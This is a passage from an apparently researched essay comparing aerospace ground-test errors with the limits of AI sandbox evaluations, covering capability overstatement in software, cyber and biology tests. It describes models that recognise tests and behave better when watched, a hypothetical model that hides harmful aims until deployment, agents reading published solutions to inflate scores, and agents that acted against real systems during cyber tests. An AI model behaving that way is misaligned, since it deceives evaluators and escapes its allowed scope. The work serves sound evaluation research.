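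Cobleigh set the limit on the error in pitching moment at 0.005 for the highest speeds, assuming that computer models would already have corrected the X-33's prediction for hot gas. The Shuttle's error was 0.03 when divided by the average width of the wing, or about 0.011 when divided by body length, as the X-33's figures were. Cobleigh warned that the limit would need to be larger without the correction, and 0.005 would have covered less than half of an error like the Shuttle's. NASA cancelled the X-33 in 2001 before it flew, so nobody could compare the limits with its actual errors.

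NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket that first flew in November 2022, had no relevant flight record to borrow from. Lee, Shea and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Quantification of Artemis I Space Launch System Integrated Aerodynamics Databases*, describe how engineers combined five estimates of error for the main part of the climb:

*u* = *F*√(2*c*² + *r*² + *m*² + *t*² + *g*²)

Here *c* is the calibration error of the force sensors, *r* is the scatter between repeated tests, *m* is the error from fitting a smooth surface to scattered measurements, and *t* is the disagreement between two wind tunnels. *F* is a small safety factor. Adding the squares assumes the errors are independent and will rarely all be large in the same direction. Errors of 3 and 4 therefore combine to 5 instead of 7.

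The last term, *g*, is the difference between ground and flight. To estimate it, engineers calculated the forces twice with a computer model, once for wind tunnel conditions and once for flight conditions, and compared the results. This was the largest term at most Mach numbers, so much of the allowance came from the model. If the model leaves out a physical effect, that effect is missing from both calculations and therefore from *g*. The rocket stayed within the predicted range of paths on its first flight, which supports the predictions as a whole, but a single flight cannot confirm each term.

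Engineers can also use flight data to measure how much error a simplified model causes. In *Comparison of Surface Pressure Fluctuations from Flight and Wind Tunnel Tests*, Panda checked wind tunnel results against a 2019 test flight of the escape system for Orion, the crew capsule that the Space Launch System carries. Where the wakes of neighbouring escape-motor nozzles affected the airflow, the wind tunnel levels were 2 to 6 decibels too low, so the pressure fluctuations in flight were about 1.3 to 2 times as strong. Directly behind the nozzles, a model with simplified nozzles gave peaks 1 to 10 decibels too low, but the error was only 1 to 2 decibels with accurately shaped nozzles. Designers can use such comparisons to decide how much to add to later wind tunnel results.

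### Extrapolating to a perfect vacuum

Engineers can estimate a Hall thruster's thrust in space by adding gas to the test chamber and measuring the thrust at several pressures. They often fit a straight line to these measurements and extend it to zero pressure.

Reid (2015), in *Empirically-Derived Corrections for Facility Effects in Performance and Plume Measurements*, did this with a 6-kilowatt thruster running on xenon. Reid varied the pressure from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ torr while keeping the propellant supply at 20 milligrams per second. At 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ torr the thrust was 409 millinewtons, and the line reached 400 at zero. These two values give a slope of 9/1.9, or about 4.7, so the line is roughly

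*T* = 400 + 4.7*p*

where *T* is the thrust in millinewtons and *p* the pressure in units of 10⁻⁵ torr. The correction lowers the thrust by 2.2% and the efficiency from 64% to 61%.

About two-thirds of the correction comes from pressures below the lowest one tested. The measurements span only 0.7 units, over which the line rises by about 3 millinewtons, and Reid had to extend the line another 1.3 units to reach zero. If the true relationship bends within those 1.3 units, the result will be wrong even if the line fits every measurement.

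The method still works with one common fault in pressure gauges. If a gauge reads 20% too high at every pressure, the slope changes but the line still meets zero at the same thrust. A gauge that reads too high by a fixed amount would shift the answer.

Some results need a much larger correction than thrust does. Reid also measured how widely the exhaust spread, using the angle from the centre line that contained 95% of the ion current. This angle was 66.5 degrees at the lowest pressure, but the extrapolation reduced it to 42.5 degrees, so this result depends much more on the assumption of a straight line.

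Reid also tried to calculate the correction from the amount of gas drawn into the engine. The gas that entered the engine's opening explained only 0.03 amps of the measured 0.24-amp increase in current. The calculation matched the measured change once Reid counted gas crossing a hemisphere in front of the engine and assumed that 50% to 60% of it added current but no useful thrust. Because Reid chose these values to fit the same measurements, the match does not independently confirm the extrapolated thrust.

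Engineers cannot apply one thruster's slope to another. *A Facility Effect Characterization Test of the BHT-6000 Hall Thruster* (Huang, Gilland and colleagues, 2024) reports that a different engine's thrust stayed constant over the pressures tested, while its specific impulse, the thrust produced for a given rate of propellant use, rose by 1% to 1.5%. The exhaust at the sides was again much more sensitive to pressure.

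The same thruster can respond differently to pressure in different chambers. Allen, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the Response of a 9kW-Class Hall Effect Thruster*, tested one thruster at the Georgia Institute of Technology and then at the University of Michigan, matching the pressure at a gauge beside it. Thrust rose by 4% as the pressure increased in Michigan but showed no clear trend in Georgia. An engineer with only the Georgia results might have concluded that no correction was needed.

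One possible reason is that a pressure reading at one point does not determine how much gas surrounds the thruster, let alone how much the thruster draws in. When the first gauge read 5.8 microtorr in both chambers, a second gauge, placed a metre behind the thruster, read 8.7 in Georgia but only 4.8 in Michigan.

Allen and colleagues then used the fall in propellant flow as their measure instead of pressure, because an engine that draws in more gas from the chamber needs less propellant to keep its current steady. Thrust then followed roughly the same trend in the two chambers, but two of the three efficiency measures they compared still differed between them.

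They also extrapolated the shape of the exhaust to zero pressure in each chamber. If leftover gas had been the only important difference, the two results should have matched, but the exhaust was still wider in Michigan. The electrical surroundings may have contributed, since the metal surfaces were in different places. The team had also used a different cathode of the same model and different thrust stands, and it could not rule out measurement errors.

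Computer models can replace the chamber with space instead of only lowering its pressure. In *Modeling Hall Thruster Plume Expansion in Vacuum Chamber and Space Environments*, Lipscomb, Boyd and colleagues (2025) simulated the same type of engine in the Michigan chamber and in orbit at 400 km. The main beam was nearly identical in both, but at angles beyond about 110 degrees from its centre, the ion current was roughly 100 times as high in the chamber. A spacecraft designer who relied on chamber data could therefore greatly overestimate how much exhaust would strike the spacecraft.

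The simulation also gave the rate at which gas from the surroundings reached the region near the engine. This averaged 8.1 × 10¹⁸ atoms per square metre per second in the chamber, about 160 times the 5.1 × 10¹⁶ in orbit. The team left for later work feeding these rates back into its engine model to find their effect on thrust. The simulation does not replace ground tests, because the team had adjusted that model to match ion speeds from experiments. Without detailed measurements from orbit, engineers have few ways to check either the simulations or the straight-line method.

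### Flight tests in small steps

The Shuttle's engineers could check their predictions in flight, but a large error might endanger the crew. They therefore made the first re-entry as gentle as possible, with no test manoeuvres. They also restricted the angle of attack, the air pressure on the vehicle and the position of the centre of gravity. They planned to relax these restrictions gradually on later flights, until the centre of gravity could lie anywhere within a range of about 32 inches, so that the Shuttle could carry more varied cargo.

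Each descent lasted about 30 minutes and allowed only one manoeuvre at any speed and altitude. From the fifth flight, software could briefly move one control surface or fire a thruster while sensors recorded the response. Engineers used another program to calculate the aerodynamic coefficients from the recordings. They simulated every manoeuvre with worst-case errors before flight, and the crew could stop a manoeuvre by moving the control stick.

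The engineers also found a way to study a forward centre of gravity before flying with one. A Shuttle with its centre of gravity further forward would need its elevons, the hinged panels on the rear of the wings, raised higher. The engineers planned to raise them a little more over successive flights, using the body flap to keep the vehicle balanced. By flights 14 to 17, the elevons would reach the position needed for the most forward centre of gravity permitted.

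After the first, second and fourth flights, engineers put corrected coefficients into the simulators they used to check later flights. The thrusters that turn the nose sideways had been consistently more effective than predicted, so the engineers raised the predicted effect, reduced the allowance for error and moved the forward limit on the centre of gravity between the fifth and sixth flights. This made it safe to carry the cargo planned for the seventh and ninth flights.

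The engineers did not extend every correction to conditions they had not tested. At high speeds, the ailerons worked better than predicted when the elevons were lowered, but the trend suggested that the ailerons might work worse than predicted when the elevons were raised. The engineers had no flight data for raised elevons, so they kept the original prediction for those positions and planned later flights to test them.

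To correct their predictions for the climb, engineers also had to change the flight conditions deliberately. They planned the fourth flight at a different angle of attack to tell whether the errors were constant or changed with the angle. They found that both the predicted forces and their change with angle were wrong. Flight instruments could also give wrong readings. A check after the fifth flight showed that several important strain gauges, which measure how much the structure deforms, had the wrong scale or reversed signs.

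The corrected data sometimes placed tighter limits on flights. Lower drag at the rear of the Shuttle added about 1,000 pounds of payload capacity, according to Wallace and colleagues. But new estimates of wing loads required the Shuttle to climb with its nose another two degrees below the airflow, which reduced capacity by about 1,100 pounds.

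## How far does the comparison with ground testing hold for AI?

The errors in wind tunnels and vacuum chambers came from four kinds of facility effect, and each has a counterpart in AI sandboxes:

| Kind of effect | In a ground test | In an AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| A missing condition | Cold air around the model Space Shuttle | A payment service that never fails |
| An added condition | Leftover xenon in a thruster's vacuum chamber | A task's solution left where the agent can find it |
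| A scale that the test cannot reach | The Reynolds number of a full-size airliner | Failures too rare to appear in any affordable number of runs |
| A support or instrument that disturbs the result | The strut that holds a wind tunnel model | Scaffold instructions that conflict with the task |

Missing conditions are especially common in agent sandboxes. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes their typical failure as leaving out the physical, legal, privacy and security consequences of an agent's actions.

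Whether a feature of a sandbox counts as an artifact depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. For example, a sandbox may stop an agent before it finishes by limiting the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that the model can read and write. That limit distorts a forecast of what an attacker with a large budget could achieve, but it should be part of the test when the forecast is for a product with the same limit.

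### Which differences matter

Aerodynamicists know the equations that govern moving air, and they can use them to work out which differences between a tunnel and flight matter. NASA derives the Reynolds number from the momentum equation, which applies Newton's second law to a gas. One term in the equation describes inertia and has a typical size of *ρV*²/*L*. Another describes viscosity and has a typical size of *μV*/*L*². Dividing one by the other gives

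(*ρV*²/*L*) / (*μV*/*L*²) = *ρVL*/*μ* = *Re*

If this ratio is the same in the tunnel and in flight, viscosity has the same relative importance in both, even though the model is much smaller than the aircraft.

The Buckingham Π theorem limits how many such ratios engineers need. Valorani (2026) explains in *The Algebra of Units* that they can combine the quantities they measure into a smaller set of numbers without units, and that the physics depends only on those numbers. Suppose the drag on an aircraft at a fixed angle of attack depends on its size and speed and on the air's density, viscosity and speed of sound. Including drag, there are six quantities measured in three basic units (mass, length and time), which leaves 6 − 3 = 3 numbers, the drag coefficient, the Reynolds number and the Mach number. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Similarity in Wind Tunnel Testing*, lift and drag coefficients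 in many applications depend only on the Reynolds number, the Mach number and the angle of attack, so a test that matches all three should give the right coefficients.

Engineers can also use these numbers to judge an imperfect test. *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes tests of a system for flying through city winds at about 1/32 scale, with a 31 cm gap representing a street 10 metres wide. The tests did not match every number, but they were useful as long as the main features of the wind and the controller's response times were consistent between the two scales.

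Similarity numbers do not help if engineers leave out a quantity that matters, as they did with the ratio of specific heats for the Shuttle. But once they suspected that heat mattered, they could calculate its effect from the equations.

AI evaluators have no equations of this kind. If a sandbox has fictional customers, a short time limit and a payment service that always works, the evaluator has no theory for predicting which of these will change the result most, or whether improving one could make up for another. Evaluators also lack a complete list of what an agent will encounter. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that anyone can define a probability distribution over all possible inputs to a language model, but that defining one does not justify using it to describe deployment. The evaluator still has to explain why the tested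 conversations represent the intended use.

The measured quantity is also harder to define for AI. A drag coefficient depends on a shape and the flow around it, while a harm rate depends on the model, the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and how the evaluator chose the sample, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). A stricter grader can therefore raise the rate while the model stays the same.

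*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers the nearest thing AI has to a similarity number. Its method rates each task's demands, profiles each model's abilities, and uses both to predict whether a model will succeed at a new task. In a study of 15 language models and 63 tasks, it predicted success better than the black-box baselines did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The scales describe tasks in terms that carry over from one test to another, much as a Mach number carries over from a wind tunnel to flight. But the scales predict only success at a task, and the shop also needs to know how often its agent will lie about a refund.

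Researchers might eventually find better numbers from data. Valorani recovered the correct dimensionless numbers for a compressor from raw measurements, without supplying the physics. But he measured physical quantities with known units, and there is no known unit for how realistic an invented customer is.

For now, evaluators can use a checklist. Singh and colleagues propose judging a sandbox on fifteen aspects, including timing and network realism, and making claims about deployment no stronger than the weakest aspect they depend on. In their hypothetical example, a robot passes a large simulated test but then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulation used an idealised gripper and perfectly regular timing. More realistic images would not have revealed the problem. A checklist can show evaluators which evidence is missing, but not how large the resulting error will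 be.

### A model that can respond to the test

A model aircraft cannot recognise that it is in a wind tunnel, but an AI model receives much of its test environment as input. It may recognise the test and behave differently, as some models do. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the test setting as one of the inputs that determine behaviour. It measures how much a model's behaviour on the same tasks differs between test-like settings and settings close to ordinary use.

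An average can hide this difference completely. Suppose one agent is honest in every test-like conversation and dishonest in every ordinary one, while another is honest half the time in both. An evaluator who runs equal numbers of each kind and reports only the average will get 50% for both agents, however many conversations the test includes. Vishwarupe and colleagues use a similar example to prove that averaged scores cannot reveal the difference. Evaluators could detect it by reporting the two settings separately, provided the model treats one of them as ordinary use.

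A similar problem can arise even if the model has no concept of a test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that acts exactly like a safe one unless its input contains a feature that is rare in tests and common in deployment. If the feature appears in one test conversation in 10,000, a set of 2,000 conversations has an 82% chance of missing it. The shop's agent could get a perfect score and then fail with most real customers.

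### The argument that a difference always remains

More realistic tests should reduce these problems, but one argument holds that they can never remove them:

1. Until evaluators trust a model, they have to limit the harm it can do during a test.
2. A useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and therefore some power to do harm.
3. So even the most realistic test differs from deployment in at least this respect.
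4. A sufficiently capable model could detect the difference, at least some of the time.
5. If the model had harmful aims, it could behave well whenever its actions seemed to have no real effects, and pursue those aims only when they did.
6. Good behaviour in safe tests therefore cannot rule out harmful behaviour in deployment.

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) gives an earlier and broader argument that training alone cannot make a powerful AI safe, because in dangerous settings the AI will inevitably meet problems unlike those in its training.

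Like sandboxed AI evaluations, wind tunnel tests are safer than the real use they are meant to predict, since no crew is aboard. This doesn't make wind tunnel results less accurate, because the forces on an aircraft don't depend on whether lives are at stake. In an AI evaluation, the difference in stakes could change the result, because the AI might detect it and have a reason to behave differently.

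Evaluators cannot easily measure how well a model detects that it is being tested. They could compare its behaviour in a mock test and a mock deployment, but the mock deployment would also have to be safe, so it would be another test. The model might recognise both as tests.

Tests should be safe, and useful deployments carry some risk, but the size of that risk varies a great deal. If the shop's agent can refund at most £20 at first, its early live conversations will be only slightly more dangerous than its last sandboxed ones. The shop can then raise the limit gradually. O'Connor, a former flight test engineer, recommends a similar approach in *The Right Stuff for AI*, but warns that the safe limits for an AI system may involve many more dimensions than those for an aircraft, and may keep changing if the system continues to learn.

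Small steps work less well against a model that can wait, because it could behave well at every stage until it found an opportunity that no sandbox could imitate. It might need only one such opportunity in a billion real conversations, and evaluators cannot run a billion tests to look for the same behaviour.

A more promising reply is that the model may not be able to tell a test from real use. A dummy payment service can return the same confirmation as a real one. The AI company Anthropic tried to make Petri, its automated tool for testing model behaviour, more realistic by rewriting the test scenarios and adding a realism classifier. Across ten models, both changes reduced how often the models showed awareness of being tested. Three other AI models judged this from the transcripts, so they could have missed a model that recognised the test without showing it.

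Evaluators can also start tests from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* describes two further approaches, limiting what models learn about evaluations during training and directly suppressing their awareness of being tested.

Evaluators might also try to estimate an upper limit on what a model could detect. A team of trusted experts using AI tools could explore both the test environment and a real one. If they could not tell the two apart, a model of similar ability might not either. This inference is uncertain because language models can pick up clues in text that people miss. It also would not extend to a model much more capable than the team.

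The argument also depends on the model having harmful aims and hiding them consistently. A model without such aims might notice that a payment service was fake and still treat customers the same way. A model with them would have to guess which situations the evaluators had already covered, and evaluators can make this harder by choosing tests unpredictably.

The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt any claim that tests alone have proved a very capable model safe, but a much weaker reason to expect a large error in the shop's forecast of false refund claims.

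### Exact copies and real records

AI evaluators have some advantages over aircraft engineers. They can test the exact model that customers will use instead of a small replica. They can also run thousands of copies, change one feature of the sandbox and run them all again, whereas the Shuttle's engineers had to spread their test manoeuvres over many flights. And AI companies can forecast a new model's behaviour by replaying real conversations with earlier models.

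Thousands of runs can still be too few for rare harms. Kaur considers how much a test with no harmful results should change an evaluator's mind about which of two harm rates is correct. If the higher rate is *p* and the lower one is half of it, the number of clean results needed to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate is approximately

*n* ≈ ln 10 / (0.5*p*)

For *p* = 1%, an exact calculation gives 458 runs. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, the number is about 4.6 million. The calculation assumes that the runs are roughly independent, so repeating a few similar scenarios would provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

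A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide the same evidence with far fewer runs. Suppose a method of provoking harm works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one, while ordinary prompts cause harm once in 1,000 tries on the unsafe model and once in 2,000 on the acceptable one. Kaur calculates that a single failure to provoke harm with this method would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts. A method that works equally well on both models provides no evidence, however often it succeeds.

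### Which lessons carry over

In both fields, repeating a test cannot remove an error that every run shares, but testers can reveal such an error by deliberately changing a suspected cause. Huang and colleagues varied the gas pressure and electrical surroundings of a thruster to put limits on how it might behave in flight. The shop could keep the model and customer requests the same, make its dummy payment service fail more often, and see whether false claims increase.

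Straight-line extrapolation applies only partly to AI. Thruster engineers can extend a line to zero pressure because pressure has a numerical scale and a meaningful zero. The shop could similarly vary the payment service's failure rate and extrapolate to the rate it sees in real use. It cannot do this for how convincing its invented customers are, because that has no comparable scale.

Using earlier systems' errors to estimate a new system's error is also less reliable for AI. Wahls warns that this is riskiest for novel aircraft, and a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in unmeasured ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly advises treating a single study's result as evidence about one configuration, not AI in general. If earlier models never recognised that they were being tested, their errors could lead evaluators to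 badly underestimate the error for a model that does, much as data from slower aircraft did for the Shuttle.

Evaluators also need a separate allowance for each outcome. Marks and colleagues' thruster model captured the trend in the engine's current between ground and orbit but missed the trend in thrust. Vishwarupe and colleagues likewise measure a separate differential for each kind of behaviour.

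A model's ability to recognise a test weakens some conclusions more than others. An agent that breaks into a sandboxed network without using a shortcut has shown that it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. A low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If being tested suppressed the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment would be 25%. An allowance like the Shuttle's would cover that error only if it were at least 20 points wide, and evaluators may have no record from earlier models that would lead them to choose one so large.

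## Why do capability scores overstate or understate what agents do in real use?

A capability score is usually too high when the sandbox leaves out obstacles that the agent will meet in deployment. It is usually too low when the evaluator gives the agent less time, money or help than a real user would. Many tests have both faults, so an evaluator often can't tell from the test alone whether the score is too high or too low. Researchers have compared tests against more realistic trials in software, cyber attack, biology and shopkeeping.

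### Artifacts that raise or lower scores

Most sandboxes for testing cyber attacks have no defenders. The agent can try everything without being caught, which raises its score, whereas a real intruder who scans a network too noisily may set off an alarm and lose access. The online shop's sandbox has a similar fault if none of its simulated customers tries to talk the agent into an undeserved refund.

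Evaluators also prepare the agent's environment. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR set up a working copy of each software project so that the agent could start immediately. This was fair for a comparison with the projects' own developers, who already have such a copy, but it would overstate how well an agent does when users give it a half-installed project. Unreliable tools have the opposite effect. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 attack a practice network of 15 machines containing 27 flags, hidden pieces of text that prove an attacker has broken in. Eight of ten single-agent runs ended with at most one flag because connections dropped or tools froze.

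Many tests cover only the start of a job. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most cyber tests end once the agent has broken in, although a real intruder may lose that access when the machine restarts. Success at one step can be a poor guide to success at a long job because the chances multiply. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time and cannot recover from a failure will complete ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The true figure may be higher because agents can often notice and repair a mistake.

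Automatic graders check only what their designers thought to check. A score is therefore too high when a program passes every test but is so badly written that nobody would want to maintain it. Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests taken from real software projects sometimes reject valid solutions because the tests were written to check one particular change.

An agent may also look up the answer instead of working it out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that some agents' logs showed them searching online for the benchmark instead of solving the task. On the 15-machine practice network, a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents seemed to capture 19 flags, but the agents had read published solutions, and researchers could verify only 14. Answers can also get into a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*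 (2026) gives this as a reason to abandon that benchmark, a popular set of 500 software tasks. Users may be glad of an agent that looks things up, but looking up an answer will not help with a problem that nobody has solved.

Small token budgets lower scores. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still making progress at that limit.

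Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's best performance, also lowers scores. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that in late 2024 the best available scaffolds raised success on the SWE-bench software tasks by almost 40% compared with a basic one. The institute accepts that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do at their best. It also restricted agents' internet access after some acted against real systems during its cyber tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This could add to the underestimate, because real attackers still have internet access.

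Strong elicitation can cause the opposite error, because a team of specialists may get more out of a model than ordinary customers will.

### Software that passes its tests

Open-source software allows a convenient comparison because each project's maintainers decide whether a proposed change is good enough to merge. In its 2025 study, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

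Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, so the sample is small. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

Those judgements came from METR, not from the projects' maintainers. In a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would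 score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their automated score. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Automatic grading best explains the gap, because both figures describe the same code and only the judge changed. But the size of the gap also depends on the study's design. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems, and it does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the models. On the other hand, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four passing attempts in the earlier study shared, so they might have rejected more under normal standards.

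The models in the study improved over time. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the improvement was mostly in code quality. Automated scores seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, this estimate fell to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap describes 2025 models, and an evaluator would need new reviews before applying it to a model from late 2026.

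### Cyber attacks with and without defenders

The AI Security Institute's practice network, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It warned that the network had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. The result therefore does not show whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

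Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of defenders by adding them to simulated networks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attacked for up to an hour, first alone and then while AI defenders blocked traffic and closed security holes. The numbers of flags it captured were:

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| A defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
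| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting a single machine did little on the larger network, because the attacker could use others with the same weakness.

The zeros probably overstate what defenders could achieve in a working company. On the larger network, they blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A company could not do this for long, because its staff and customers need those servers. The researchers counted only captured flags, so shutting down the network did not hurt the defenders' score.

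The defenders also had administrators' passwords and full knowledge of the network. In a more elaborate exercise modelled on a technology company, a defender with a 30-minute head start reduced the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%. A smaller defending model detected the attacker sooner but did not reduce the number of machines taken over. Some of the researchers work for the company that supplied this exercise, so independent replication would be useful.

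Ordinary security controls can also stop an agent when nobody is watching. Chen and colleagues gave five agents limited access to machines and asked them to keep that access after events such as a restart. Each agent had three tries at every task and needed to succeed only once. On 128 of the tasks, the team compared success rates with and without controls such as a rule that only digitally signed software may run. The controls reduced success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points, depending on the agent, to between 5.5% and 13.3%.

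In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten security professionals and several AI agents to look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each finding on its difficulty and seriousness. An agent using ARTEMIS, the team's own scaffold, came second overall.

The trial also revealed how much a practice test can hide about elicitation. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with ARTEMIS and with a simpler scaffold called CyAgent, both on the live network and on Cybench, a set of short security exercises:

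| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Cybench exercises solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |

The difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent on Cybench was small enough to be chance, but on the live network ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much. Each Cybench exercise involves a single machine, so an agent gains little from planning over many hours. ARTEMIS divides the work among several agents, keeps notes and resumes from summaries, which are more useful on a large network. An evaluator who had compared the scaffolds only on Cybench could have chosen CyAgent and seriously underestimated GPT-5. The exact ratio is uncertain because each combination had only one live run.

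Scaffolds also affected whether the models would attempt the work. Claude Code and a scaffold called MAPTA produced no findings because their models refused the task, but ARTEMIS got the same underlying models to do it. A score of zero for those two scaffolds would not measure the models' skill.

ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because reaching it required a graphical interface. It found the flaw after the team gave it hints about where to look. It also found another flaw that every professional missed, on an old server that modern browsers refused to open but command-line tools could reach. Even this live network was easier to attack than a normal one, because the IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked.

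Missing defences best explain high scores on practice networks, since Mayoral-Vilches et al. and Chen et al. both found that scores dropped sharply when they added defences to the same environments. A weak scaffold can partly offset this overstatement by lowering the practice score. The two errors do not reliably cancel, because an attacker can improve the scaffold even if the target's defences stay the same.

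A score can become outdated when a model is updated but keeps its name. The AI Security Institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 6 successes from 3, but this version also finished a second practice network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest core score with the standard scaffold in Chen and colleagues' study, failed every time. The low success rates in that study are therefore probably a poor guide to what models available in December 2026 can do against similar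 controls.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a test network, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The tests also ran with the models' safeguards against misuse switched off, so members of the public would get different results.

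The AI Security Institute has tested models on a staging version of its own systems, with detection tools like those it uses in live operation. For under £150, one model found a five-step attack that gave an ordinary user access to other people's data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The detection tools flagged some of the model's activity, but in a real attack the outcome might depend on how quickly someone acted on those alerts.

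### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AI models overtook experts with PhDs on written biology questions in early 2024, according to the AI Security Institute. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than those experts. Evaluators worry that such models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses, but answering questions is only part of that work.

Two studies measured how much AI helped novices, one with written tests and the other in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% when they could also use AI models, about 3.4 times as many. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

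In the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks, which together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose their own materials and received no training beyond laboratory safety and a short course on using AI. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

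Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The team had expected about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit at the much lower rates observed.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. When growing human cells, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before they stopped. After seeing the data, the team combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is below the 3.4-fold increase on written questions, though the comparison is rough because answering a question and completing a laboratory task are different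 outcomes with different starting rates.

Written tests leave out the physical work, which may explain part of the gap between scores and real use, but not all of it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Yet AI helped most with growing cells, which is a hands-on task. Participants had more trouble using it for molecular cloning, in which they had to choose DNA fragments and reagents before assembling them. The models often gave them wrong sequences, an error that could occur just as easily in a written test.

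Part of the gap may come from elicitation. Experts write many of the questions in biology benchmarks, and an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, while a novice may not know what to ask. About 40% of the novices with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped. Hong and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap came from the novices' difficulty in using the models and how much came from the tests' failure to represent laboratory work.

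The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a novice working alone, so it would tend to overestimate what such a person could achieve. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one complete project. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

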